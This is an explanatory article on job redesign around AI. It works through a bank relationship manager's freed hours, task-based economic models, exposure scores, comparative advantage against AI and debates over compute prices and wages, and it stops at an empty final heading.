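# Redesigning jobs around AI: where freed working time goes and what people should do with it

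## What does it mean to redesign a job around AI?

Job redesign means deliberately changing which tasks make up a job, how people do them, and who does them. Management researchers have studied it since at least the 1970s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have revived interest in it because they can draft reports, summarise meetings and answer routine emails, which take up much of the week for many office workers. Once a program does some of this work, somebody has to decide how to use the freed time. Governments, employers and researchers often recommend keeping the workers and moving their time to work that people supposedly do better than machines, chiefly leading others, building relationships and taking responsibility for risk.

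The advice to redesign jobs around AI rests on five separate claims, which are hard to tell apart because people use the terms loosely.

### Tasks, jobs and one banker's week

A task is a unit of work that produces an identifiable output, such as a credit memo, the document in which a bank sets out the case for a loan. A job is the set of tasks an employer assigns to one person. A skill is a capability that a worker brings to a task. Employers can reassign tasks quickly, but workers need time to develop skills.

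The most detailed official instructions for redesign come from Singapore. The country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) produced *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (2020) with another state agency and a university research centre. In its release notice, *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI Now Available* (2020), PDPC called it Singapore's first guide for companies on managing AI's impact on employees. The guide defines a task by an action, an object and a purpose. It divides an information security analyst's job, for instance, into eleven tasks, including monitoring virus reports, training users and documenting policies. Skills alone would be too vague, since creativity means something different for a product designer than for a graphic designer.

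A hypothetical relationship manager at a bank works 40 hours a week, looking after a set of clients and arranging their loans. The bank brings in an AI system that drafts documents and handles routine correspondence, and the manager's week changes as follows.

| Work | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 12 | 4 |
| Email and scheduling | 8 | 4 |
| Credit-risk checks | 8 | 8 |
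| Time with clients | 8 | 8 |
| Leading junior staff | 4 | 4 |
| Checking the AI's output | 0 | 3 |
| Free | 0 | 9 |

Suppose AI saves a manager 12 hours in a 40-hour week, but the manager spends 3 of them checking what it wrote, so 9 are free. Freed time always means this net figure, the hours a task no longer needs because of AI minus the hours spent prompting and checking. The net can be negative. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 workers, found a small group of users whose tasks took longer with AI, and attributed this to the time spent learning the tool, prompting, and difficulty fitting it into old routines. Nine hours is also a generous assumption, since it is 22.5 per cent of the week and the average user in the survey saved 3.8 per cent.

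If the manager spent all nine freed hours on clients, client time would rise from 8 hours to 17. Spending them on risk work would raise that from 8 hours to 17, and spending them on leading junior staff would raise that from 4 to 13. The manager could also use the time to produce more documents. Even if all the checking is counted as document work, the old volume now takes 7 hours instead of 12, so nine more hours would more than double it. The bank could instead shorten the week to 31 hours, or employ fewer managers, since 31 people can now do what 40 did if the work divides neatly. These options could be combined. Some of the time may never appear on any schedule, because workers can keep it as slack during the day, which Suh and Oh found to be the main outcome in Korea.

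### Automation, augmentation and exposure

Automation means that AI completes a task without a person, while augmentation means that a person completes it with AI's help. Which term applies depends on how the task is defined. For example, a manager at a bank might correct a credit memo that AI drafted. If the task is to produce the memo, this is augmentation. If the bank treats drafting and checking as separate tasks, then AI has automated the drafting and the checking is new human work, even though the manager does the same thing in both cases.

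Economists draw a related distinction in the task-based model, where output comes from many tasks, each done by either workers or machines. Restrepo (2025), reviewing that model, distinguishes between technology that makes workers more productive in tasks they already do, technology that lets machines take over some of those tasks, and technology that creates new tasks. Each type affects the demand for labour differently. The manager's 3 hours of checking are a new task.

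AI companies define automation in yet another way. The June Economic Index report from Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, counts a conversation as automated when the user gives little or no input. That includes both a bare instruction to translate a document and an exchange in which the user asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version. Many office workers would describe the second as working together with the tool. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) defines augmentation as collaborative interaction in which the AI complements the user. These are sensible ways to classify chats, but the share of chats that are automated should not be read as the share of jobs that are.

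Exposure is an estimate of how much of a task or job current AI could do or speed up, not a measure of how much people use it. For the best-known version, in *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human annotators and GPT-4 judge whether access to a language model could at least halve the time each task in American occupations takes, with no loss of quality. They estimated that a language model alone could speed up about 15 per cent of all US worker tasks that much, and that software built on top of such models would raise the share to between 47 and 56 per cent. They note that the measure does not distinguish helping workers from displacing them, and that technical feasibility guarantees neither.

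Even as a measure of feasibility, exposure depends on who scores it. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, a study of the UK Civil Service, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which three leading AI models applied the Eloundou rubric word for word and produced average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. They also define exposure differently, as the share of a task's substantive content that current AI could perform. There is also a wide gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Anthropic compares three figures for the same occupations: the share of tasks that a language model could theoretically do, the share that workers say AI could do for them, and the share that appears in records of Claude's use. On average, the theoretical share is the highest and the share in Claude's records is the lowest. A high score for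 the relationship manager's documents would not show whether the bank had bought any software or what it did with the 9 hours.

### Redesign, new tools and job cuts

If the bank buys the AI system but keeps each manager's clients, targets and job description the same, it has only given staff a tool, and managers will fill the nine freed hours out of habit. If it keeps its total workload the same and reduces its 40 managers to 31, it has cut posts. It redesigns the job when it changes the mix of tasks. For example, it might double the time set aside for client visits, have a specialist do the first check of AI drafts, and give each manager two more juniors to train. A redesign may or may not come with job cuts, and it does not have to favour human contact.

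Singapore's official advice to firms treats using AI tools and redesigning work around them as different stages. The *AI for Enterprise Impact Playbook*, by the Infocomm Media Development Authority and two workforce agencies, sorts firms into four levels. A firm at the lowest level uses off-the-shelf tools separately, with no link to its business systems. Only at the third level has it redesigned workflows around AI.

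Most firms that adopt AI have not gone that far. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports a survey of 2,560 private-sector establishments, conducted for Singapore's Ministry of Manpower early in 2026. Among firms with more than 500 employees that used AI or planned to, 63.3 per cent provided AI tools to staff or intended to, while 22.5 per cent had begun or planned job redesign and new progression pathways. Of the firms of all sizes already using or piloting AI, 18.9 per cent said they had redesigned job roles, 11.2 per cent had redeployed workers to new roles and 6.2 per cent had reduced headcount. These are shares of firms, not of jobs, and each employer decided for itself what counted as a redesign. Still, providing tools was much more common than redesigning jobs, and cuts that employers attributed to AI were less common than either.

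Redesign also needs an aim. Ledingham and colleagues asked a language model to improve the task mix of 10,000 civil service roles, without showing it any exposure scores. In its proposals, administration fell from 30.0 to 24.6 per cent of working time, while assurance work, mostly checking outputs, rose from 8.7 to 14.5 per cent. Much of the remaining time went to routine reporting and monitoring. No department carried out the model's proposals, so they are weak evidence of what managers would do. But they do show that a redesign with no stated goal for the freed time can easily produce a job that consists of supervising software.

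### The proposal in its own words

PDPC's guide describes the common proposal as a procedure. An employer breaks the job into tasks, assesses what AI could do in each, and decides which to automate, which employees should do with AI's help, and which to leave to people. The employer then asks managers and staff which tasks they value, sets a timetable, and combines the tasks into a new job. In one worked case, AI takes over a private bank relationship manager's generic compliance and disclosure work, with human oversight for now. The manager still recommends products, with AI's help, while finding new clients and building trust stay with people. An employee in that case told interviewers that "the most human part of this job is communicating with the client". In another example, lawyers move from proofreading standard contracts to legal research, deal structuring and client relationships.

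In the guide, PDPC states that it does not mean to suggest that firms should apply AI in a way that ensures no job loss. The guide also predates ChatGPT, and it describes AI as a narrow technology that will change work "task-by-task, and not job-by-job". By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that its models operate for hours on their own. Firms can still use the sorting procedure, but they would need to redo any sorting done in 2020, and the guide allows for repeated rounds.

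The Singapore government has more recently described AI's effect on jobs in more positive terms. According to gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition* (2026), firms that adopt AI are shifting workers towards "higher-value tasks", and AI cannot replace human judgment, empathy or genuine connection.

Some banks say AI has freed their staff's time for other work. In *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology*, the British bank NatWest Group credits AI summaries with freeing 30 per cent more time for its private-banking relationship managers to talk to customers. In *How AI helps us create long-term value*, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO says its assistant drafts credit proposals, which gives corporate bankers more time to analyse and structure loans. Both banks have a reason to present AI well, and neither shows what the extra conversations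 or analysis were worth.

In *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT's Sloan School of Management object that measures of exposure to AI lump automation and augmentation together. They propose to start from the qualities AI does not easily replicate, which they group as empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. They find that American work shifted towards tasks that score high on these qualities between 2016 and 2024. They acknowledge that their regressions are not causal, and the growth in such work does not establish that AI is bad at it.

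### Five premises

Put together, these statements assume that:

1. AI frees time on balance, after prompting and checking.
2. Workers can move that time to other tasks.
3. People have a comparative advantage in those tasks.
4. More of those tasks is worth having.
5. Employer and worker both have reason to make the change.

The sections that follow test each one. The bank is right to send its manager out to see clients only if all five hold, and any one can fail while the others hold. If checking took 12 hours instead of 3, no time would be free. If the nine hours came in ten-minute gaps between meetings, the time might be free but too broken up for a client visit.

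A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less of value elsewhere than another producer would, even if the other producer is better at the task. Support for the premise that people have this advantage over AI in some tasks often consists of what workers believe. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents named building trust and managing people among the things AI could never do, and those with at least 15 years' experience were especially likely to do so. They know their work and may be right, but they have a stake in the answer, and the sample leans heavily towards computing and management.

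A manager could be much better than any machine with clients and still have little use for a seventeenth hour with them if they wanted only eight. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent. Gans agrees that the remaining work may grow to fill the day, with better service and perhaps more demand. But lawyers who lose 90 per cent of their tasks to AI might also find that there is less legal work to do and that firms need fewer of them.

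The remaining issue is motive. The bank might see a larger and more certain gain in paying 31 managers than in keeping 40 with fuller schedules, and the manager might prefer to go home earlier. PDPC warns of a rift between senior management and staff if a firm becomes more efficient while its employees get stagnant wages, heavier workloads or unreasonable targets. A worker who expects that outcome has good reason to keep quiet about the nine hours.

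## How does the task-based model describe a job?

PDPC recommends that employers list a job's tasks and sort them between AI and people. Economists do much the same in the task-based model, which assigns each task to the worker or machine that can do it most cheaply. The number of people a firm wants in a job depends on how many of the job's tasks go to machines and how much the remaining tasks are then worth.

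### From routine work to new tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) set out an influential early version of the model in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They argued that computers replace people in mental or manual tasks that follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication. Computers raised American employers' demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and they traced more than half of that shift to changes in the tasks people did within occupations that kept the same name.

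In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) trace the mathematics back further, to a 1998 growth model by Zeira in which innovation moves production from labour to capital. Autor, Levy and Murnane used three broad kinds of task, while a 2011 model by Acemoglu and Autor used a continuous range of tasks and three skill levels of worker. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) then allowed technology to create tasks as well as take them away.

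Older models treated new technology as making a whole class of workers more productive at everything. As Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo point out, a better drill does not make a worker better at other tasks. In the older models, technology that favoured skilled workers still raised the wages of the unskilled, whereas in the task-based model a new technology can lower a group's wages by taking over its tasks.

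### Which tasks go to the machine

Write W for the hourly wage and A(x) for how much of task x a worker completes in an hour. Write R for the hourly rental price of the machine and B(x) for how much of the task it completes in an hour. The firm gives task x to the machine when

R / B(x) < W / A(x)

The left side is the cost of having a machine do one unit of the task, and the right side is the cost of having a person do it. Suppose the bank's relationship manager costs $60 an hour and writes a credit memo in three hours, so a memo costs $180. A program takes five hours per memo but rents for $10 an hour, so its memo costs $50 and the bank automates the task. If managers earned $15 an hour, their memos would cost $45 and people would keep the work. The same software can therefore automate a task in one country or firm but not in another.

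The rule assumes that the two memos are equally good. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, treats workers and machines as perfect substitutes within a narrowly defined task, such as welding a car body. He acknowledges that this may not hold in dealings with customers, some of whom prefer a person. That exception covers much of a relationship manager's work.

The firm then combines the tasks into a product. The usual formula is

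Y = [ y(1)^((λ−1)/λ) + y(2)^((λ−1)/λ) + … ]^(λ/(λ−1))

where Y is output, y(1), y(2) and so on are the amounts of each task completed, and λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It measures how readily a firm uses more of one task in place of another when their relative cost changes. If drafting becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to client meetings, the bank uses about λ per cent more drafting per meeting.

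Suppose the cost of drafting halves. If λ is 0.5, the bank uses about 1.4 times as much drafting per meeting at half the cost, so drafting's share of spending falls and the share spent on meetings rises. If λ is 2, it uses four times as much drafting per meeting, and drafting's share rises. If λ is 1, the shares stay the same. Economists call tasks complements when λ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Advice to move people towards clients fits complements much better, because cheaper drafting then makes client time a larger share of the bank's spending. The advice is much weaker if customers would happily take more paperwork and fewer visits.

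### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from an accounting identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of bought-in materials and services, and the labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers. When λ equals 1, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. So if the bank's lending division has value added of $100 million and people do 70 per cent of its tasks, its wage bill is $70 million.

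The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. If AI takes over a tenth of the division's tasks, people are left doing 60 per cent of all its tasks, and with value added unchanged the wage bill falls to $60 million.

The productivity effect works in the other direction. Cheaper lending lets the division do more business, which creates more work in the tasks that people still do. If value added rises to $110 million, the wage bill recovers to $66 million. Value added would have to rise by nearly 17 per cent to bring the wage bill back to $70 million. How far value added rises depends on how much cheaper the machine is than people. If AI does that tenth of the work for 5 per cent less than people did, total costs fall by only half a per cent, which will attract few new borrowers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like this "so-so" because they displace workers and save little.

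The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. If such tasks bring the human share back to 65 per cent, the wage bill is $71.5 million, slightly more than it was at the start. The manager's three hours of checking AI drafts would count as such a task for as long as a person does the checking.

Reinstatement has mattered a great deal in the past. In their 2016 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that about half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2007 came from the faster growth of occupations with new job titles. In a 2019 paper, they decomposed changes in the American wage bill and found stronger displacement and considerably weaker reinstatement over the previous thirty years than in the decades before. They also assume that people have the advantage in the new tasks they study, and acknowledge that machines have it in some others, such as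 automated detection. If a second AI system can check the first one's drafts, that new task doesn't create work for people.

### How an exposure score is built

To apply the model to a real job, economists need to know which of its tasks AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues rated 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They rated a task E1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, E2 if that would need further software built on the language model, and E0 otherwise. Each occupation then gets a strict score that counts only E1 tasks, a middle score that adds E2 tasks at half weight, and a generous score that counts both in full. Tasks that O*NET marks as core to the occupation count twice as much as the others.

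In the relationship manager's week, documents take 12 hours and email and scheduling take 8, so 20 of 40 hours are exposed and the score is 0.5. That score depends on how exposure is counted. For example, a chatbot might be able to handle the email by itself, while the documents need software with access to the bank's client files.

| How the manager's job is scored | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
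| All exposed hours | 20 of 40 | 0.50 |
| Only hours a chatbot could halve by itself | 8 of 40 | 0.20 |
| Email in full, documents at half weight | 14 of 40 | 0.35 |
| Exposed tasks, ignoring hours | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Exposed tasks, with all but email counted double | 3 of 9 | 0.33 |

The result also depends on whether checking time is counted. The software saves well over half the time spent on drafting alone, but only 42 per cent of the time spent on documents once checking is included. Under a strict reading of the rubric, documents then no longer count as exposed, and the score falls to 0.2 even though the software is the same.

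The ratings are rough. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 81 per cent of the time on whether a chatbot alone would be enough. But each answered yes for only about one task in seven, so most of that agreement could come from both answering no, and the correlation between their answers was 0.22. On the generous measure the correlation was higher, at 0.65. Eloundou and colleagues also mention that barbers had reasonably high exposure when they left out how important each task is to the job.

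A single score for an occupation also hides differences between the people in it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) notes that younger workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks than experienced ones, so the same score can mean different things for a trainee and a veteran. In the UK Civil Service, Ledingham and colleagues found that 65.3 per cent of the variation in exposure was between tasks within the same role, while profession and grade together explained 4.0 per cent.

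### Average exposure and concentrated exposure

Two jobs can have the same average exposure but very different prospects. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which took over most of what an operator did, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists keep their jobs and spend the time they save on something else.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, turn this contrast into two numbers. Give each task j a weight w(j), with the weights adding up to 1, and an exposure e(j). The average exposure of the job is

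m = Σ w(j) e(j)

and the concentration of exposure is the variance around that average:

C = Σ w(j) [e(j) − m]²

Weight the manager's tasks by hours, and score documents and email at 1 and everything else at 0. Then m is 0.5 and C is 0.25. A colleague whose every task is half exposed also has an m of 0.5, but a C of zero, and has no untouched task to move into. To a first approximation, employment in a job changes by

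−a × m + b × C + the effect of the firm's own growth

b is positive, and a is positive if the firm can replace labour with AI within a task more easily than it can replace one occupation's work with another's.

The concentration term is the part of the model that comes closest to describing how freed time is redirected. Workers divide a fixed number of hours among their tasks, and when AI improves unevenly they move hours from tasks with above-average exposure to the others. If the manager's unexposed tasks all became equally more valuable, the nine freed hours would go to them in proportion to the time they already take. The manager would spend 3.6 more hours on credit risk, 3.6 on clients and 1.8 on junior staff.

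To test this, Hampole and colleagues used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings from publicly traded American firms, mainly for 2014 to 2023. They used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI, such as forecasting fraud in car loans, from the job descriptions of people who had built AI systems for their employers. They then compared the wording of each use with O*NET's task descriptions and counted a task as exposed to that use when the match was among the closest 5 per cent. This let them calculate the average and concentration of exposure for each occupation in each firm.

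Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do might have developed differently even without it. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues used the fact that firms tend to keep recruiting from the same universities. BNY Mellon, for instance, hires heavily in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while its competitor State Street hires heavily in New England. If the universities where a firm usually recruited later sent more graduates into AI work, that firm could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects.

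They measured effects per standard deviation, a unit for the typical spread between cases. One standard deviation more average exposure lowered an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 per cent. A job one standard deviation above average on both measures would therefore lose about 7 per cent relative to other jobs in the firm. This combination is common, since the two measures have a correlation of about 0.67. Firms that adopted more AI also grew faster, and hired more as they did.

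The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. Without the university method, the same data give a loss of 5.7 to 8.7 per cent from average exposure and a gain of only 1.3 to 1.9 per cent from concentration, which offsets about a fifth of the loss instead of half. Hampole and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to errors in measuring exposure, but the estimate then depends a good deal on the correction. Their method can only show how jobs fared relative to each other, not whether total employment rose or fell. Their measure of AI adoption stops in 2023, so it mostly misses generative AI. They calculate that legal occupations gained 7.6 per cent, partly because the AI of that decade did little legal work, which few people would expect to remain true.

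Evidence since ChatGPT's release supports the first half of the result better than the second. Ledingham and colleagues ran a similar test on Civil Service vacancies. An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure was associated with 10.4 per cent fewer postings in the second year after the release. The estimated effect of concentration was positive, as the theory predicts, but not statistically significant. The researchers had no data on which departments actually used AI.

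*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job loss in American payroll records up to June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. This is roughly what one would expect if junior jobs really are narrower, although it does not prove that narrowness is the reason.

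### What the model gets right

The model explains how a firm can grow and hire while paying workers a smaller share of its income. In Restrepo's review, French manufacturers that adopted robots raised value added by 20 per cent and employment by 10 per cent, while labour's share of value added fell by 4.3 percentage points. He warns against reading such figures as good news for workers in general, because adopters grow partly at their competitors' expense.

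The task-based model also fits the data well across whole groups of workers. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo divided the American workforce into 500 groups by characteristics such as age, gender and race, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. In groups that lost 10 per cent of their tasks to automation, wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and hours worked per adult fell by 8.2 per cent. New tasks had the opposite effect. Automation and new tasks together explained between 67 and 84 per cent of the changes in pay between groups. Very few theories of wages explain as much, though the evidence comes mostly from older machines and software.

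Early signs of the same movement have appeared with language models. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report that American workers with high exposure to AI now switch activities within their jobs noticeably more than others do. These workers have also become less likely to find or change jobs, so they may be switching activities partly because they lack other jobs to move to.

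### What the model leaves out

In the formula for output, tasks affect one another only through their quantities. More client meetings make an extra memo more useful, but writing the memo does not improve the meetings. In a real bank, the manager may know which questions to ask a client because they spent an evening on the client's accounts. Eloundou and colleagues concede that some tasks have to come before others, and that lists of tasks may miss things a job tacitly requires. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs do not break down into tasks. Other economists have built models in which one badly done task can spoil the rest.

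The model of Hampole and colleagues also lets workers move between tasks too easily. An extra hour on the same task yields less than the one before, but workers need no training to switch tasks, clients are always free to meet, and free time never comes in fragments too short to use. The hours always add up to a full working week, so the slack that Suh and Oh found in Korea cannot occur. In effect, the model assumes that workers can move freed time to other tasks. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) relax part of this with a task-based model in which people build up skills and choose occupations, and ask how quickly workers can retrain. Their model is more useful for studying moves between occupations than for working out how a manager could use a free afternoon.

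Restrepo defines an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and in Hampole and colleagues' model workers pick a job and then divide their time within it, but neither model includes the employer's choice of which tasks go into a job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes between employers changing the mix of jobs they advertise in response to AI and changing the tasks within comparable jobs. Exposure scores for whole occupations cannot detect the second kind of change. If one bank moved all its credit memos to a specialist team and another left them with its relationship managers, the relationship managers at both banks would get the same score.

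## What does it mean to have a comparative advantage over AI?

The advice to spend the relationship manager's freed time on clients assumes that people have a comparative advantage in client work. Comparative advantage depends on what each producer gives up to do a task, so a person can have it even over an AI system that is better at everything. Being better, in the sense of completing more of a task per hour to the same standard, is an absolute advantage. David Ricardo formalised the idea of comparative advantage in 1817, and economists first used it to explain why countries trade.

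### Memos and reviews

Suppose a bank can use an hour of AI capacity to produce either 10 credit memos or 2 reviews of a client's loans and plans for the coming year. A person can produce 1 of either in an hour. The AI has an absolute advantage in both tasks. But a review takes half an hour of AI capacity, which could have produced 5 memos, while a person who does a review gives up only 1 memo. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in reviews, and the AI has it in memos.

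Say the bank has 10 hours of AI capacity and 10 hours of staff time a day, and needs 10 reviews.

| Who does the reviews | Reviews | Memos |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 100 |
| AI | 10 | 60 |

If the AI does the reviews, it spends 5 hours on them and writes 50 memos in the other 5, and the staff write 10, for a total of 60. If the staff do the reviews instead, the AI can write memos for all 10 hours and produce 100. That is 40 more memos a day, although nobody works longer or gets better at anything.

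While AI capacity is scarce, the staff can also earn good money. If each memo is worth $20 to the bank, half an hour of AI capacity spent on memos produces $100 of value. The bank would pay a person up to $100 for a review, provided the review is worth that much.

### When the bank can buy more AI

Now suppose the bank can buy as many hours of AI capacity as it likes for $4 each. An AI memo costs 40 cents and an AI review costs $2. Each review still uses as much AI capacity as 5 memos, so the person still has the comparative advantage in reviews. But the bank no longer loses any memos when it uses AI for a review, because it can buy another half-hour of capacity. It therefore doesn't need to pay a person more than $2 for a review.

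The task-based model's cost rule, rearranged to give the most a firm would pay, is

highest hourly pay = price of an AI hour × AI hours that one hour of the person's work saves

which here is $4 × 0.5. A manager who costs $60 an hour would be worth employing for reviews alone only if an AI hour cost at least $120.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, derives the same limit for firms in general. One more worker lets a firm rent fewer machines without losing output, and the firm bids the rent it saves as a wage. Unlike the memo example, the paper's rule also counts coordination, the output people may add by helping everyone else work together. In one example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, and people would rather not work than earn less than 0.6 of a machine's rent. On tasks alone a person replaces half a machine, so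 nobody would work. But if people score 0.95 for coordination and AI scores 0.80, a person's coordination is worth about another 0.14 of a machine, which is enough for people to stay. Once AI scores 0.90, that coordination is worth only 0.08, and they leave. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why counting reviews could undervalue a manager who makes a whole team work better.

The $4 is also invented. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave hourly rental prices of $9.52 and $10.85 for two Nvidia AI chips in late November. If one chip-hour did the work of one AI hour in the example, a person's review would be worth about $5. The comparison is loose because a large model runs on many chips at once and serves many users, but the rental price would have to be more than ten times as high to reach $120.

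### Is computing capacity scarce?

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about whether computing power will be scarce or cheap in a world with very capable AI. The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known argument for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He grants that AI may become better than people at every task. But AI needs computing power, and people do not. The supply is limited at any moment, so each use of AI competes with all the others.

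In Smith's example, a given amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment or $2,000 doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor would produce $200 in the appointment. The human should see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value there, because the compute is worth more in engineering. Smith argues that good jobs for everyone are possible, and that people will have them if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that many people had read it as a promise of such jobs.

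Smith argues that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant, in response to critics who often say that compute will become very cheap. The more AI produces, the richer society gets and the more people will pay for AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of using it for anything else keeps rising.

That argument works if the amount of compute is fixed, but it is much weaker if suppliers can keep adding more. A hospital pays the market price for compute, not the value of its best use elsewhere. If suppliers can provide another hour of compute for $4, competition will keep the price near $4. Once there is enough compute for both the engineering and the appointment, the engineering's $2,000 value doesn't affect what the hospital pays.

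The question is then how fast the supply of compute can grow. A May 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib sides with Smith. It says the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but chips can become only about 140 times denser before transistor gates shrink to the width of an atom. That isn't a convincing limit on price, because chips did not become anything like 280 times denser in those two years. Most of the saving must have come from other sources, and could again. The essay's stronger point is that total demand rises as unit costs fall. It concedes that if compute does get cheap enough, the floor under wages falls too.

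A few weeks of server and chip prices are weak evidence about the next decade. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of servers after years in which the industry had assumed that demand was insatiable. In the same weeks, EconoTimes reported that the price of one Nvidia chip rose while the price of another fell.

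In the extreme case, AI costs nothing and anyone can copy it without limit. The Harvard economist David Deming restated the optimistic argument on his podcast in 2026, and named Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, as his friendly opponent on whether comparative advantage survives in that case. By the rule above, if an AI hour costs nothing, an hour of human work that saves AI time earns nothing either, so only work that AI can't replace at any price would still pay.

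### Quality, overheads and new factories

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the blogger Steve Newman accepts the principle but thinks it depends on assumptions that advanced AI would break. One is that people and AI do equally good work. Suppose a person's reviews miss one more failing loan in every thousand than the AI's do, and each missed loan costs $10,000. Each human review then costs the bank, on average, $10 more in losses, which is more than the $2 price of an AI review.

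The comparative advantage argument also assumes that dealing with people costs nothing. If a manager on $60 an hour takes five minutes to brief a colleague, the briefing costs $5. If the AI needs no briefing, the bank would lose money by giving the colleague the task, even if the colleague worked for free. Newman also doubts that people can retrain fast enough as the remaining jobs change. Smith shares this worry, and imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, then moving on to better uses after the medical schools have withered.

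A reader of Newman's post defended Smith on the first two points, arguing that AI's owners would earn so much from research on fusion or disease that ordinary customers could not afford to hire AI and would accept slower, worse human work. This is a good reply when compute is scarce. An extra $5 or $10 in costs hardly matters if a person's review saves $100 of AI time, but it rules the person out if the review saves only $2.

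Newman then wrote to Smith, and published their March 2024 emails as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked why anyone trying to maximise output would keep people employed instead of putting every spare resource into building more chip factories. Smith had cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a bottleneck that applies only to AI. Newman replied that the world could still build more factories, of an older type if necessary, and Smith agreed.

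By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on most of the economics. If some natural limit holds back the supply of AI, there should be plenty of work for people. Governments could create the same effect by capping data centres' energy use, or share out the wealth so that people would not need jobs. Without any of these, many people could become very poor, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman does not expect a serious natural limit, while Smith said this depends on the technology.

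### Work that doesn't pay enough to live on

Even a permanent comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Charles Dillon argues in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that the principle shows how to divide tasks to produce the most, but the market wage for a person's share of the work can still be less than they need to live. Barnett (2025) agrees in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* and explains how this might happen. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, so adding AGI is like adding workers. The economy can also add machines and buildings for them to use, but it can't add land in the same way.

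Barnett writes output as a constant × labour^a × capital^b, where a + b is less than 1 because land is fixed. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, and both labour and capital grow a hundredfold, the wage falls by about 37 per cent, to 100^(−0.1) or 0.63 of its original level, even though capital has kept pace with labour. Barnett thinks better technology may more than offset this for many years, but he expects innovation to slow eventually. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are one analyst's guesses about wages, and living standards could differ because people may have other income.

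Debates about this often cite horses. They presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after the engine arrived, but owners got rid of most of them anyway. Smith argues that this happened because horses competed with other uses of city land and human care, and that people could lose a similar competition with AI for energy. He expects governments to prevent that, but this is a political prediction that doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

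*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons to expect people to fare better with AI than horses did with engines. First, engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had no comparative advantage, whereas AI's lead over people varies greatly by task. Second, people can use new technology to become more productive, which horses could not do. Third, people own the AI, so they will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

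The best reply to this is a comment on the LessWrong page *What about the horses*. Producing a new human worker takes around 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Over time, a person's advantage has to be large enough to make up for that difference too. Tabarrok himself doesn't think high wages are guaranteed, and he would worry about fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which could replace many workers without making society much richer.

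### Restrepo's wage result

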